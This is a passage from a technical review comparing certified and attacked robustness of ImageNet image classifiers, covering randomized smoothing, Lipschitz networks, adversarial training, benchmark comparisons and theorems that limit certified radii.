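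Images generated by a diffusion model largely fixed this. They raised the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2% at 36/255 and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255. Doubling the network's size then helped again, raising these figures to 81.7% and 55.8%. On CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images spread over 100 classes, the generated images raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 44.1% to 51.2%, and the larger network reached 55.2%.

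Generated images seem to help less on ImageNet. They added 3.1 points to BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255, compared with 7.7 points on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that ImageNet already has 1.28 million training images, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000. Hu and colleagues did not use generated images for LipNeXt on ImageNet, and they leave training on large collections of captioned images to future work. LipNeXt is a very large Lipschitz network, and the ImageNet training set may be too small for it.

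### What the comparison can and cannot support

Pretraining is the most serious confounder, because the classifiers behind the diffusion denoisers had learned from far more images than ImageNet contains, while the Lipschitz networks had not. But smoothing is well ahead even without pretraining. The older smoothing methods also trained on ImageNet alone, and the best of them certified 44.6% at radius 1, about twice LipNeXt's 22.4%. They also certified 57.0% at radius 0.5. A certificate at 0.5 covers every smaller radius, so the same classifiers must certify at least 57.0% at 36/255, the radius that the Lipschitz papers chose, against 41.2% for LipNeXt.

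Differences in image size also make radii harder to compare, though less obviously. Carlini and colleagues report radii for 224×224 images, but their diffusion model works on 256×256 images, and the BEiT classifier they use takes 512×512, according to Zhang and colleagues. The same visible pattern has a 14% larger ℓ2 size at 256 pixels than at 224, so two papers that add noise at different image sizes can report the same radius for slightly different attacks. Near radius 1, the σ = 0.5 curve of Carlini and colleagues falls by about 3 points for every 0.1 of radius, so a 14% discrepancy changes accuracy by 4 or 5 points. That could easily change which of two smoothing methods scores higher, but it is far too small to explain the gap between smoothing and Lipschitz networks.

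Recent smoothing methods are tested on only 1,000, 250 or 100 images, so many of the differences between them are no larger than their standard errors. Lipschitz results on the full validation set are precise to about 0.2 points, but the half-point difference between LipNeXt and BRONet with generated images could still come from chance variation in a single training run.

Smoothing and Lipschitz networks also differ in the kind of proof they provide. Hu and colleagues argue that a 0.1% failure rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, where a guarantee has to be absolute. That rate hardly matters when comparing accuracy. The number of runs needed per certificate is a much bigger practical difference between the two families.

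## Accuracy under attack and the gap to certified accuracy

The best ImageNet classifier keeps 71% accuracy under attack when every pixel value may change by up to 4/255, up from 38% in 2021. Smoothing and Lipschitz certificates do not cover changes that large. At an ℓ2 radius of 2, where both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy have been measured, the best accuracy under attack has risen by 29 points since 2021 and the best certified accuracy by about 10. The gap on ImageNet has therefore probably not narrowed, although differences in image size make the latest comparison uncertain.

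### Adversarial training

Most classifiers with high scores under attack come from adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, write the goal as finding the weights θ that minimise

the sum over training images x with label y of: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y).

The maximum is the loss under the worst allowed change. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD moves the image a small step in the direction that increases the loss, pulls it back if it has left the allowed set, and repeats. On ImageNet, most groups use one to three steps per training image. Each step adds a forward and backward pass through the network, so two-step adversarial training takes about three times as much computation as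 ordinary training.

A short search usually misses the worst change to an image, so adversarial training minimises an underestimate of the worst-case loss. This training can make a network much harder to fool, but it doesn't prove that the network is robust.

Most of the recent gains on ImageNet came from better training recipes. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, a small ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) initially had 37.1% accuracy under attack at ℓ∞ 4/255. Initializing it from an ordinary pretrained network raised this to 41.6%. Stronger data augmentation (randomly distorting and mixing the training images) then raised it to 46.5%, and training for 300 epochs instead of 50 to 48.6%.

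They also replaced the network's first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few overlapping convolutions. This raised accuracy under attack by only 0.9 points at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, but from 38.0% to 48.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 2, although training never used ℓ2 attacks. Networks that seem equally robust to one kind of change can therefore differ a lot in their robustness to another.

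### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Accuracy under attack depends on the attack, so researchers needed a common one. AutoAttack, published in 2020, runs four attacks on each image. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, the third searches for the nearest decision boundary, and the fourth uses only the network's outputs. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its ImageNet test uses an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 and 5,000 validation images, which gives a sampling error of about 0.7 points.

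Adding an attack can lower measured accuracy but never raise it, because an image counts as correct only if it survives every attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested RobustBench networks on 1,000 ImageNet images, first with 100 steps of PGD and then with AutoAttack. For eleven of the networks, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack. A Wide-ResNet led a small transformer by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but trailed it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack.

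AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples. RobustBench therefore lists a "best known" accuracy beside the standard score, and on CIFAR-100 this changed the ranking. MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in a trained network's features, had apparently raised one network's accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%. An attack adapted to MeanSparse cut the second figure to 42.25%, eliminating the improvement. The best known attack on the original network lowered its score by only 0.01 points.

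RobustBench's rules are meant to prevent larger errors of this kind. They restrict networks that use random numbers or run an optimisation loop while classifying, since either can defeat a gradient-based attack without making the network robust. The leaderboard accepts models with robustness proofs, but its ImageNet entries are adversarially trained networks, so it is almost no help in comparing attack scores with certificates on ImageNet.

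### ImageNet scores since 2021

The next table shows how much accuracy under attack has risen. The 2020 to 2023 figures come from Singh and colleagues, who measured older networks as well as their own.

| Network | Year | Clean | Under attack, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Under attack, ℓ2 radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 2020 | 68.8% | 38.1% | 22.1% |
| ViT-S, a small transformer | 2021 | 66.6% | 36.6% | 41.4% |
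| XCiT-L12, a larger transformer | 2022 | 73.8% | 47.6% | 49.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional first layers | 2023 | 75.2% | 56.3% | 49.4% |
| ViT-B with convolutional first layers | 2023 | 76.3% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| MeanSparse Swin-L | 2024 | 78.8% | 62.1% | – |
| AdvXL ViT-g | 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% |

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvXL, a large-scale adversarial training method. Training used 5.12 billion image samples at 84×84 pixels, followed by about 45 million at 224×224 and 336×336. The small images kept the compute for the first stage manageable. Most of them came from DataComp-1B, a collection of captioned web images roughly a thousand times the size of ImageNet.

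Wang and colleagues report that AdvXL beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points and the ℓ2 record by 14.2, which puts the old records at 59.6% and 56.2%. The old ℓ2 record matches the ViT-B result of Singh and colleagues at radius 2, so AdvXL's ℓ2 score is almost certainly for that radius too.

AdvXL is nine points ahead of the top ImageNet network on RobustBench. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed a July 2026 snapshot of that leaderboard and found 30 ImageNet networks, none newer than 2024. MeanSparse Swin-L was first with 62.12% accuracy under attack. That score may be slightly too high, since an adapted attack erased the gain from MeanSparse on CIFAR-100. Of the 30 networks, 29 used no training data beyond ImageNet, so the leaderboard mainly shows what adversarial training can do without AdvXL's extra images.

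Robustness still comes with lower clean accuracy. Bunzel compared each of the 30 networks with an ordinarily trained one of the same architecture and found an average drop of 8.5 points. AdvXL's clean accuracy of 83.9% is high for a robust network and close to the diffusion denoiser's 82.8% at σ = 0.25.

Accuracy under attack also depends strongly on the radius. One ConvNeXt-B that Singh and colleagues trained for a radius of 4/255 had 75.9% clean accuracy at 224×224 pixels. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 66.9% at 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255 and 30.4% at 8/255.

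### Three different gaps

"The gap" between proved and measured robustness can mean three things. The same-model gap is one classifier's accuracy under attack minus its certified accuracy, and it comes from loose proofs and weak attacks. The best-model gap is the difference between the highest accuracy under attack and the highest certified accuracy at the same norm and radius, usually from two different classifiers. The benchmark gap compares the usual tests in the two research areas, which are ℓ∞ 4/255 for attacks and small ℓ2 radii for certificates.

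| Gap on ImageNet | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 | Has it narrowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | No like-for-like figure | No like-for-like figure | No like-for-like figure | Unknown |
| Best models, ℓ2 radius 2 | 41.4% attacked, 30.4% certified: 11 points | 56.3% attacked, at least 30.4% certified: up to 26 points | 70.4% attacked, about 40% certified: about 30 points | Probably not |
| Best models, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 38.1% attacked, no certificates | 59.6% attacked, no certificates | 71.0% attacked, no certificates | No, it has widened |
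| Usual benchmarks: attacks at ℓ∞ 4/255, certificates at ℓ2 0.5 | 38.1% attacked, 57% certified | 59.6% attacked, 71.1% certified | 71.0% attacked, 74% certified | Not like for like |

### One model, attacked and certified

The clearest measurements of accuracy under attack and certified accuracy on the same model are for BRONet. Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a medium-sized version and compared the results with its certificates on three datasets of small images, but not on ImageNet.

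| Dataset | Clean | ℓ2 radius | Certified | Under AutoAttack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.1% | 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 |
| | | 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 |
| | | 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.3% | 36/255 | 40.0% | 47.3% | 7.3 |
| | | 72/255 | 28.7% | 41.0% | 12.3 |
| | | 108/255 | 19.4% | 35.5% | 16.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 41.0% | 36/255 | 29.2% | 36.3% | 7.1 |
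| | | 72/255 | 19.7% | 31.7% | 12.0 |
| | | 108/255 | 12.3% | 27.5% | 15.2 |

In the table, the gap at least doubles from the smallest radius to the largest. On CIFAR-10, 69.9% of images have a certificate at 36/255, and 69.7% are still classified correctly under attack at 72/255. The other two datasets show nearly the same pattern, so the certified radius seems to be about half the radius at which AutoAttack starts to succeed.

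If this also held on ImageNet, the gap between a model's accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy would be about 10 points at 72/255. The best BRONet certifies 40.7% of ImageNet images at 36/255 and 30.3% at 72/255, so roughly 41% would survive an attack at 72/255. This is only a guess based on results for smaller images, but it would be easy to check.

The experiment does not show exactly how much of the gap comes from the proof and how much from the attack. Loose proofs probably account for more of it, at least at the two larger radii. BRONet is a deterministic network with usable gradients, the kind that AutoAttack handles well. For the comparable CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench, the best known attack improved on AutoAttack by only 0.01 points, so better attacks are unlikely to remove most of a 22-point gap.

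A Lipschitz certificate can be loose partly because it assumes that the scores change at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, compared the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants with an estimate of how fast the network's output changes near each image. For four versions of LiResNet, a network built for certification, the product was between 1.1 and 1.7 times the local estimate, so the bound is fairly tight. For an ordinary ResNet-110 trained without noise, the product was about 23 billion and the estimate was 235.

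Some networks have certified accuracy almost equal to their accuracy under attack. Lai and colleagues list published CIFAR-10 results for networks trained with bound propagation. At ℓ∞ 8/255, one of these networks had 35.4% accuracy under attack and 35.3% certified accuracy, so both the proof and the attack must be nearly exact. But its clean accuracy was only 48.9%, so closing the gap this way sacrifices a lot of accuracy on clean images.

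On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 2/255, the best of the listed bound-propagation networks kept 65.9% accuracy under attack and certified 62.7%. A large BRONet, which was not trained for ℓ∞ changes, kept 68.8% under attack. Changing every value in an image by 2/255 produces an ℓ2 change of about 111/255. BRONet certifies 42.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, so it certifies slightly less than 42.5% at ℓ∞ 2/255. Its accuracy under attack is about 3 points higher than the other network's, but its certified accuracy is at least 20 points lower.

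### Attacks on smoothed classifiers

For smoothing, there is one useful measurement on ImageNet, although it is of radius instead of accuracy. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. For each correctly classified image with a certified radius R, they searched for adversarial examples beyond R. They found one within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%.

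For about half the images, the certified radius was at least half the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The rest may have been robust beyond twice that radius, or the attack may have missed adversarial examples within it. The factor of two is similar to the BRONet result, but smoothed classifiers are harder to attack well because the attack has to estimate gradients from random noisy copies of the image.

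Delattre and colleagues studied why smoothing certificates fall below attack scores. The standard theorem allows for a worst case in which the base classifier switches its answer abruptly at a flat boundary. If a network's class probabilities can change by at most L per unit of distance, they need a distance of at least 1/L to go from 0 to 1, so the smoothed probability falls more slowly than in that worst case. With L = 4 and σ = 0.12, this distance is 0.25, or about two standard deviations of the noise. By their formula, the certified radius is then about 18% larger for an image whose leading label barely has a majority, and about 11% larger when that label has a probability of 0.99.

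In a CIFAR-10 experiment with a noise-trained LiResNet, this correction moved the certified curve closer to the accuracy under attack. The corrected certificates are not valid, because Delattre and colleagues estimated L by searching for steep directions, which can miss the steepest one. Their attack used 40 steps of PGD and did not target the smoothed classifier directly, and they say the measured accuracy under attack is probably slightly too high. Loose proofs and weak attacks therefore both contribute to this gap, in unknown proportions.

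Sampling adds a third source of looseness, since the usual procedure assigns all votes outside the top class to a single rival. Treating all 1,000 ImageNet classes separately avoids this, but it splits the allowed 0.1% failure probability into 1,000 parts. Delattre and colleagues use a first batch of votes to sort the classes into groups, usually three to five, and split the failure probability among those. On ImageNet this kept much of the benefit of both methods without extra network computation. They conclude that loose confidence intervals don't explain the whole gap.

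### The best attacked model and the best certified model

These ImageNet attack scores and certificates can be compared directly only at ℓ2 radius 2. In 2021, the ViT-S in the table above kept 41.4% accuracy under attack, and DRT, the ensemble method for smoothing, certified 30.4%. By 2023 the best accuracy under attack was 56.3%, 26 points above DRT's certified accuracy. That gap is an upper estimate, because DensePure and DiffSmooth may have improved on DRT at this radius. The 2026 column uses AdvXL's 70.4% accuracy under attack and the 40% that a fine-tuned BEiT-v2 classifier certified on 100 test images.

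The apparent gap has nearly tripled since 2021, but image size could explain much of the increase. AdvXL finished its training on 336×336 images. If Wang and colleagues also tested it at that size, their radius of 2 corresponds to 1.33 at 224×224. The fine-tuned BEiT-v2 classifier has a certified accuracy of 64% at radius 1 and 56% at radius 1.5, which interpolates to about 59% at 1.33. The gap would then be about 12 points, almost the same as in 2021.

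Singh and colleagues had the same problem when they tested their networks on larger images. They found that higher resolution improves robustness only marginally if the ℓ2 radius grows in proportion to the image's width.

An opposite bias may make the table understate the real gaps in 2021 and 2023. The networks behind those years' attack scores had trained only against ℓ∞ changes, and training against ℓ2 changes would probably have raised their scores at radius 2.

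Certified accuracy is closer to accuracy under attack at smaller radii. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, AdvXL's accuracy should lie between 70.4%, its score at radius 2, and 83.9%, its clean accuracy. The diffusion denoiser with BEiT has certified 71.1% at radius 0.5 since 2022, so it is at most 13 points behind AdvXL and may be level with it. The gap is much larger for Lipschitz networks. LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at the smaller radius of 36/255, where AdvXL should again keep at least 70%.

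### Comparing the usual benchmarks

The last row of the table of gaps seems to show certificates ahead of attacks in every year only because the radii differ. An attacker at ℓ∞ 4/255 can make changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 6.1, so 71.0% under that attack is much harder to reach than 71.1% certified at ℓ2 0.5.

An ℓ2 certificate on ImageNet must have a radius of about 6.1 to cover every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 4/255. Smoothing at σ = 1 with 10,000 noisy copies per image cannot certify a radius above 3.2, so its certified accuracy at ℓ∞ 4/255 is zero. Accuracy under attack at ℓ∞ 4/255 has risen by 33 points since 2021, and its gap to certified accuracy has widened by the same amount.

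Researchers usually report results at nearly the same radii as in 2021, so higher certified accuracy at those radii does not bring certificates closer to the attack benchmark.

### Diffusion purification under stronger attacks

Diffusion purification uses the same kind of denoiser as denoised smoothing. It adds noise to an input, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and classifies the result, in the hope that the attacker's change disappears along with the noise. It usually involves no vote over thousands of noisy copies and provides no certificate, so the only evidence that it works is that attacks fail.

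That evidence has weakened as re-evaluations with stronger attacks found that early tests overstated the robustness of purification. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites DiffHammer, a framework used to test several purification strategies, as independent confirmation.

In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) give an example of how much the choice of attack can matter. They placed a one-step diffusion denoiser in front of DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, and measured its accuracy on PascalVOC, a dataset of everyday objects. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 3/255. Without an attack, the small version of DINOv2 had 94.9% accuracy, and light denoising left this almost unchanged at 95.5%.

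| Defence | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | PGD | 0.0% |
| Light denoising | PGD | 46.3% |
| Light denoising | SIA, a stronger attack | 2.2% |

Light denoising appears to save almost half of the images when tested only with PGD. Against SIA, it saves only one in 45, even though neither attack in the table took the denoiser into account. Belousov and colleagues found that the defence is even less effective against attacks that include a similar denoiser.

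Heavy denoising withstood every attack tested, but it reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 80.6%. It is unclear how much of this resistance is real, because the attack method drew only one fresh noise sample per step, which made its gradients very unreliable under heavy noise. Averaging gradients over many samples might make the attack more effective.

None of these results contradicts a smoothing certificate. With the diffusion model's standard noise schedule, the light setting corresponds to σ of about 0.02, where even a unanimous vote over 10,000 copies could not certify a radius above 0.1. A change of 3/255 to every value has an ℓ2 size of 4.6, which is at least 46 times larger. The heavy setting corresponds to σ of about 1, where the largest possible certificate is 3.2. This is still below 4.6, so the heavy setting's success against these attacks is also unproved.

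The certificates from 2022 have not needed a similar revision. Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and a stronger attack cannot lower that figure unless there is a mistake in the proof or its implementation, or a sampling error, which the method allows with small probability.

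## Theorems that limit the certified radius

Theorems from 2020 and 2021 show that randomized smoothing can certify large ℓ∞ changes to high-dimensional images only with very heavy noise. On ImageNet, certifying the usual attack benchmark of 4/255 requires a noise level of at least 1.9, although pixel values run from 0 to 1. These theorems limit what anyone can prove from label frequencies under noise, but they do not settle whether classifiers with that much robustness exist. The published capacity argument against Lipschitz networks is much weaker and does not explain why their certified accuracy on ImageNet is still near 40%.

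### How the ℓ∞ radius shrinks with dimension

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) studies noise drawn independently from the same distribution for every pixel value. It proves that, for p above 2, the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks at least as fast as d^(1/p − 1/2), where d is the number of values in the image. For ℓ∞ this factor is 1/√d, or 1/388 on ImageNet. For ℓ2 the exponent is zero, so the theorem sets no limit that depends on d.

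To prove the ℓ∞ case, it is enough to consider an attack that slightly brightens the whole image. Suppose the noise has mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the attacker raises every pixel value by t.

1. Subtract the original image x from a noisy copy and average the d differences. Independent noise mostly cancels in this average, which has a standard deviation of only σ/√d. The attack shifts the average by the full t.
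2. Take a base classifier that answers A when the average is below cσ/√d and B otherwise. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity lies more than c standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/c². Noisy copies of x therefore get label A with probability at least 1 − 1/c².
3. Let t = (c + 1.5)σ/√d. The average for an attacked copy is now centred 1.5 standard deviations above the threshold, so at most 44% of the copies get A. The smoothed classifier answers B.
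4. A certificate computed only from pA, the probability of the top label, has to hold for every base classifier with that pA. This classifier is one of them, so the certified ℓ∞ radius cannot exceed t.

For pA = 0.99, c is 10 and the limit is 11.5σ/√d. Gaussian noise certifies a radius of 2.33σ/√d, so a better choice of noise could multiply that radius by at most five. The real gain would be far smaller, because an average of 150,528 independent values is very nearly Gaussian unless the noise has such heavy tails that a few extreme values dominate the average.

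Some kinds of noise give a much smaller radius. If each value gets uniform noise between −λ and λ, a base classifier can return class A inside the box that the noise fills and class B everywhere outside. An attack that shifts every value by t then pushes at least one of the d values out of the box in more than half of the noisy copies once t exceeds about 1.4λ/d, so the radius shrinks as 1/d instead of 1/√d.

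Noise that is not independent could defeat the brightening argument, for example by adding a random overall brightness to each copy, which would hide the attacker's shift. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, closed this loophole. They considered any noise η that guarantees an ℓp radius ε, for every base classifier, whenever the top label's probability leads the runner-up's by more than g. Its expected squared length must be at least

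(ε² · d^(2 − 2/p) / 800) · (1 − g)/g².

The allowed ℓ∞ changes form a box whose corners lie at an ℓ2 distance of ε√d from the image. At least d/2 mutually perpendicular directions reach that far, and the noise must be wide enough to hide a shift along each of them. The squared widths add up by Pythagoras' theorem, so the average variance per pixel value grows in proportion to d. Blum and colleagues show that 99% of the values need a variance of this order.

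The growth rate is more informative than the constant. For ε = 4/255 and g = 0.5 on ImageNet, the formula requires an average noise level of only 0.3, while Gaussian smoothing needs 9, but both grow at the same rate. Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing it by √d is almost the best smoothing can do for ℓ∞.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved the most general of these results. It covers every noise distribution, even one that changes arbitrarily from image to image, and requires two properties:

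- **Robustness:** if a label gets at least a share 1/2 + s of an image's noisy copies, it keeps at least half of them after any change up to ε, whatever the base classifier.
- **Accuracy:** for any two images at distance 1 or more, some base classifier can tell their noisy copies apart with a fixed minimum reliability.

If s is small enough compared with that reliability, ε cannot exceed a constant times the smaller of 1 and d^(1/p − 1/2). Gaussian noise achieves this rate for every norm from ℓ1 to ℓ∞. The theorem therefore rules out ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii that grow with the number of pixels. Yang and colleagues do not give the constant's value, so their theorem yields no specific radius for ImageNet.

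The accuracy condition, which they call very mild, is stronger than it looks for the ℓ∞ norm, because two images are at distance 1 as soon as a single pixel value differs by 1. A dog-breed classifier does not need to distinguish two such images, and the theorem does not apply to a smoothing method that ignores the difference.

### Why the smoothing formula contains no dimension

The ℓ2 radius from ordinary smoothing is σΦ⁻¹(pA), which does not depend on d. Yet Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, derived an ℓ2 limit with a factor of 1/√d. It applies to all continuous noise distributions that are symmetric about zero. Apart from a tiny correction to pA, their formula is

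radius < (5/√d) × (the length that a share pA of the noise vectors stay below).

For Gaussian noise the two results agree. Nearly all noise vectors have a length close to σ√d, so as d increases, the second factor grows as fast as the first shrinks, and the limit is about 5σ for any d. The limit falls with dimension only if the length of the noise stays fixed, as it does in the plot by Wu and colleagues, which uses σ = 1/√d. On ImageNet this σ would be 0.0026, or two thirds of a grey level, far less than anyone uses.

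Saremi and Srivastava (2020) point out in *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* that smoothing blurs the classifier over a distance of σ√d but certifies a radius of only about 4σ. For an image with d = 1,000,000 values and σ = 1, the noise has a length of 1,000, while the certified radius is about 4. Even ten billion unanimous votes would raise that radius only to about 6.

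The harm from this mismatch depends on the image. Suppose each pixel of a 32×32 image becomes a block of 49 identical pixels in a 224×224 image. A classifier can average each block, which reduces the noise by a factor of 7, so it can tolerate seven times the noise level and certify seven times the radius. The ℓ2 size of any visible pattern also grows by a factor of 7, so the new certificate covers the same visible changes as the old one. In this example the extra pixels do no harm, because σ can grow with √d.

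A real photograph is different because its extra pixels also carry fine detail, which heavy noise destroys. Saremi and Srivastava add that in higher dimensions, noise can move an image away from natural-looking images in many more directions. They admit this argument is far from rigorous.

### The noise that ℓ∞ 4/255 requires

An ℓ2 certificate on ImageNet needs a radius of at least 6.1 to cover every ℓ∞ change up to 4/255. With 10,000 noisy copies, the certified radius is at most 3.2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so σ must be at least 1.9. The minimum falls to 1.6 with 100,000 copies and 1.4 with a million. For comparison, the pixel values of a picture have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, which occurs only when half the picture is black and half is white.

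At the minimum noise level, all 10,000 votes must agree. More noise lowers the required share of votes but makes the picture harder to recognise:

| Noise level σ | Share of noisy copies that must get the same label | Noise left after averaging blocks of 7×7 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 0.29 |
| 2.5 | 99.3% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 97.9% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 93.6% | 0.57 |

Existing classifiers are probably far from meeting these requirements. At σ = 1, the diffusion denoiser of Carlini and colleagues had 60.0% clean accuracy and certified 13.1% of images at radius 3, which is close to the largest radius it can certify.

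The last column shows why the task is not hopeless. Noise of 2 swamps each pixel, but averaging 7×7 blocks turns a 224×224 picture into a 32×32 one with noise of 0.29, in which many objects should still be recognisable.

One could also shrink the picture by averaging blocks of pixels before adding the noise. An ℓ∞ change of 4/255 alters each block average by at most 4/255. The shrunken picture has 3,072 values, so the change has an ℓ2 size of at most 0.87, and a noise level of 0.27 is enough to certify against it with 10,000 noisy copies. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Yang and colleagues, because the method can hardly detect a difference in a single pixel value and so fails their accuracy condition.

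Cohen and colleagues had already used this averaging, also called pooling, to argue that smoothing can regain the lost factor of dimension. Saremi and Srivastava object that pooling also reduces accuracy. That is a serious problem on ImageNet, where a classifier would have to distinguish 120 dog breeds using only 32×32 pixels.

### Smoothing shrinks some classes

Smoothing can also change which label an image gets, an effect Jeet Mohapatra and colleagues investigated in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2021). If a flat boundary separates two classes, smoothing leaves it in place, because half the noisy copies of any point on it fall on each side. If the boundary curves around one class, smoothing shrinks that class's region.

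If a class occupies the corner between two flat boundaries at right angles, and one other label covers everything outside, smoothing cuts off the tip of the corner. An image at distance a from both boundaries keeps its label in a fraction Φ(a/σ)² of its noisy copies, which exceeds one half only if a is greater than 0.54σ. With 100 boundaries, all at right angles to one another, an image equally far from all of them must be about 2.5σ away to keep its label after smoothing.

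Smoothing can make a class's region disappear if the region is enclosed on all sides. At σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, the noise has a length of about 97, which varies little between draws. If a class fills a ball of radius 90 and another label surrounds it, almost every noisy copy of the image at the ball's center lands outside the ball. The smoothed classifier then never predicts the class, even if the base classifier is perfect on clean images.

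Nobody knows the shapes of real ImageNet classes well enough to say how much this reduces accuracy. Training the base classifier on noisy images, or putting a denoiser in front of it, changes its decision regions and can recover some of the lost accuracy.

### Certificates that use more information

The dimension theorems assume that the certificate uses only label probabilities under one kind of noise. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* that the limits come from this assumption, not from smoothing itself.

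The clearest example uses noise spread evenly through a ball. On ImageNet, two balls of radius 97 whose centres are only 0.34 apart share just half their volume. A classifier that gives every possible image the same label can never be attacked successfully. But a certificate based only on the labels inside the first ball cannot rule out that every image outside it has a different label, so it certifies nothing beyond a distance of 0.34.

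A second measurement with a larger ball would show that the label stays the same further out. Ettedgui and colleagues therefore use one fixed noise distribution to define the smoothed classifier and other distributions only to gather information about the base classifier. The certificate takes the worst case over all base classifiers that fit every measurement. Each further measurement can only shrink this set, so the certificate never gets worse, and clean accuracy doesn't change because the smoothed classifier is the same.

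A finite number of noise distributions can provably bring the certificate as close as desired to the smoothed classifier's true robustness. The proof divides the space of images into a grid of small cells and measures the label in each one. Even halving each axis once gives 2^150,528 cells on ImageNet. The task is much easier if the shape of the boundary is known in advance. For example, if the boundary is a cone with its tip at the image, two noise distributions are enough to determine its angle.

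Ettedgui and colleagues also tested three CIFAR-10 networks trained with uniform noise. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, the top label's probability rose when they made the noise slightly wider. Under their theory, this cannot happen where the ordinary certificate is optimal, so these images are more robust than the certificate shows, though the test does not measure by how much. Ettedgui and colleagues give no ImageNet certificates and acknowledge that much work remains before anyone can compute such certificates in practice.

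*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) describes double sampling, a 2022 method that smooths with a generalized Gaussian and takes just one extra measurement, the label's probability under a truncated distribution. If the classifier almost never errs under the truncated noise, the certificate can exclude base classifiers with many errors in that region. The method's developers proved that the certified ℓ2 radius can then grow in proportion to √d, under assumptions about the base classifier. This is compatible with the earlier theorems, which apply only to certificates without the extra measurement.

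The extra information takes more computation, and the leading ImageNet results since 2022 still use the ordinary formula. Yang and colleagues report that an older method that computes many statistics of the base classifier is about 100 times slower than ordinary certification. Kumari and colleagues find that most proposed improvements to smoothing add computation. They name projection to a lower dimension as an exception, because it could both strengthen the guarantee and reduce computation.

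### Splitting the image in two

Of the methods for escaping the dimension limits, dual smoothing has the most direct ImageNet evidence. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, divide each 2×2 block of pixels along its diagonals. One diagonal goes into the first sub-image and the other into the second. Each sub-image has its own noise and its own classifier, and the method adds the two sets of label probabilities. If the top label has probability p₁ in the first sub-image and p₂ in the second, the certified radius is

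R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

To change the answer, an attacker has to alter the sub-images by amounts that add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The ℓ2 norm of the whole change is smallest when this total is split evenly, which gives the factor 1/√2. When both probabilities equal p, the radius is √2·σΦ⁻¹(p), 41% larger than ordinary smoothing certifies at the same noise level.

Xia and colleagues say that their method's upper limit falls more slowly with dimension, as 1/√m + 1/√n for sub-images with m and n values. For two equal halves, this is still proportional to 1/√d. After including the shorter noise in each half, the method raises the limit from 5σ to about 7σ, which is a constant factor of √2 and not a better rate.

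Even that gain is partly offset, because each sub-image has only half the pixels, so averaging neighbouring pixels removes less noise, by the same factor of √2. To get equally clear averages, σ has to fall by a factor of √2, which returns the radius to its original value. Any real improvement must come from how well the classifiers use the pixels they receive.

| ImageNet training method | Smoothing | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
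|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Ordinary | 48.4% | 38.0% | 28.4% |
| Gaussian noise | Dual | 52.0% | 38.4% | 29.8% |
| Consistency training | Ordinary | 54.0% | 42.2% | 35.0% |
| Consistency training | Dual | 58.4% | 44.1% | 36.6% |
| Diffusion denoiser | Ordinary | 46.2% | 31.2% | 24.4% |
| Diffusion denoiser | Dual | 53.4% | 41.0% | 32.0% |

These are the best results over two noise levels for ordinary smoothing and four for dual smoothing, measured on 500 images with a standard error of about 2 points. In the first two pairs of rows, the gains are about 4 points at radius 0.5 and under 2 points at larger radii, so the evidence for an improvement is modest.

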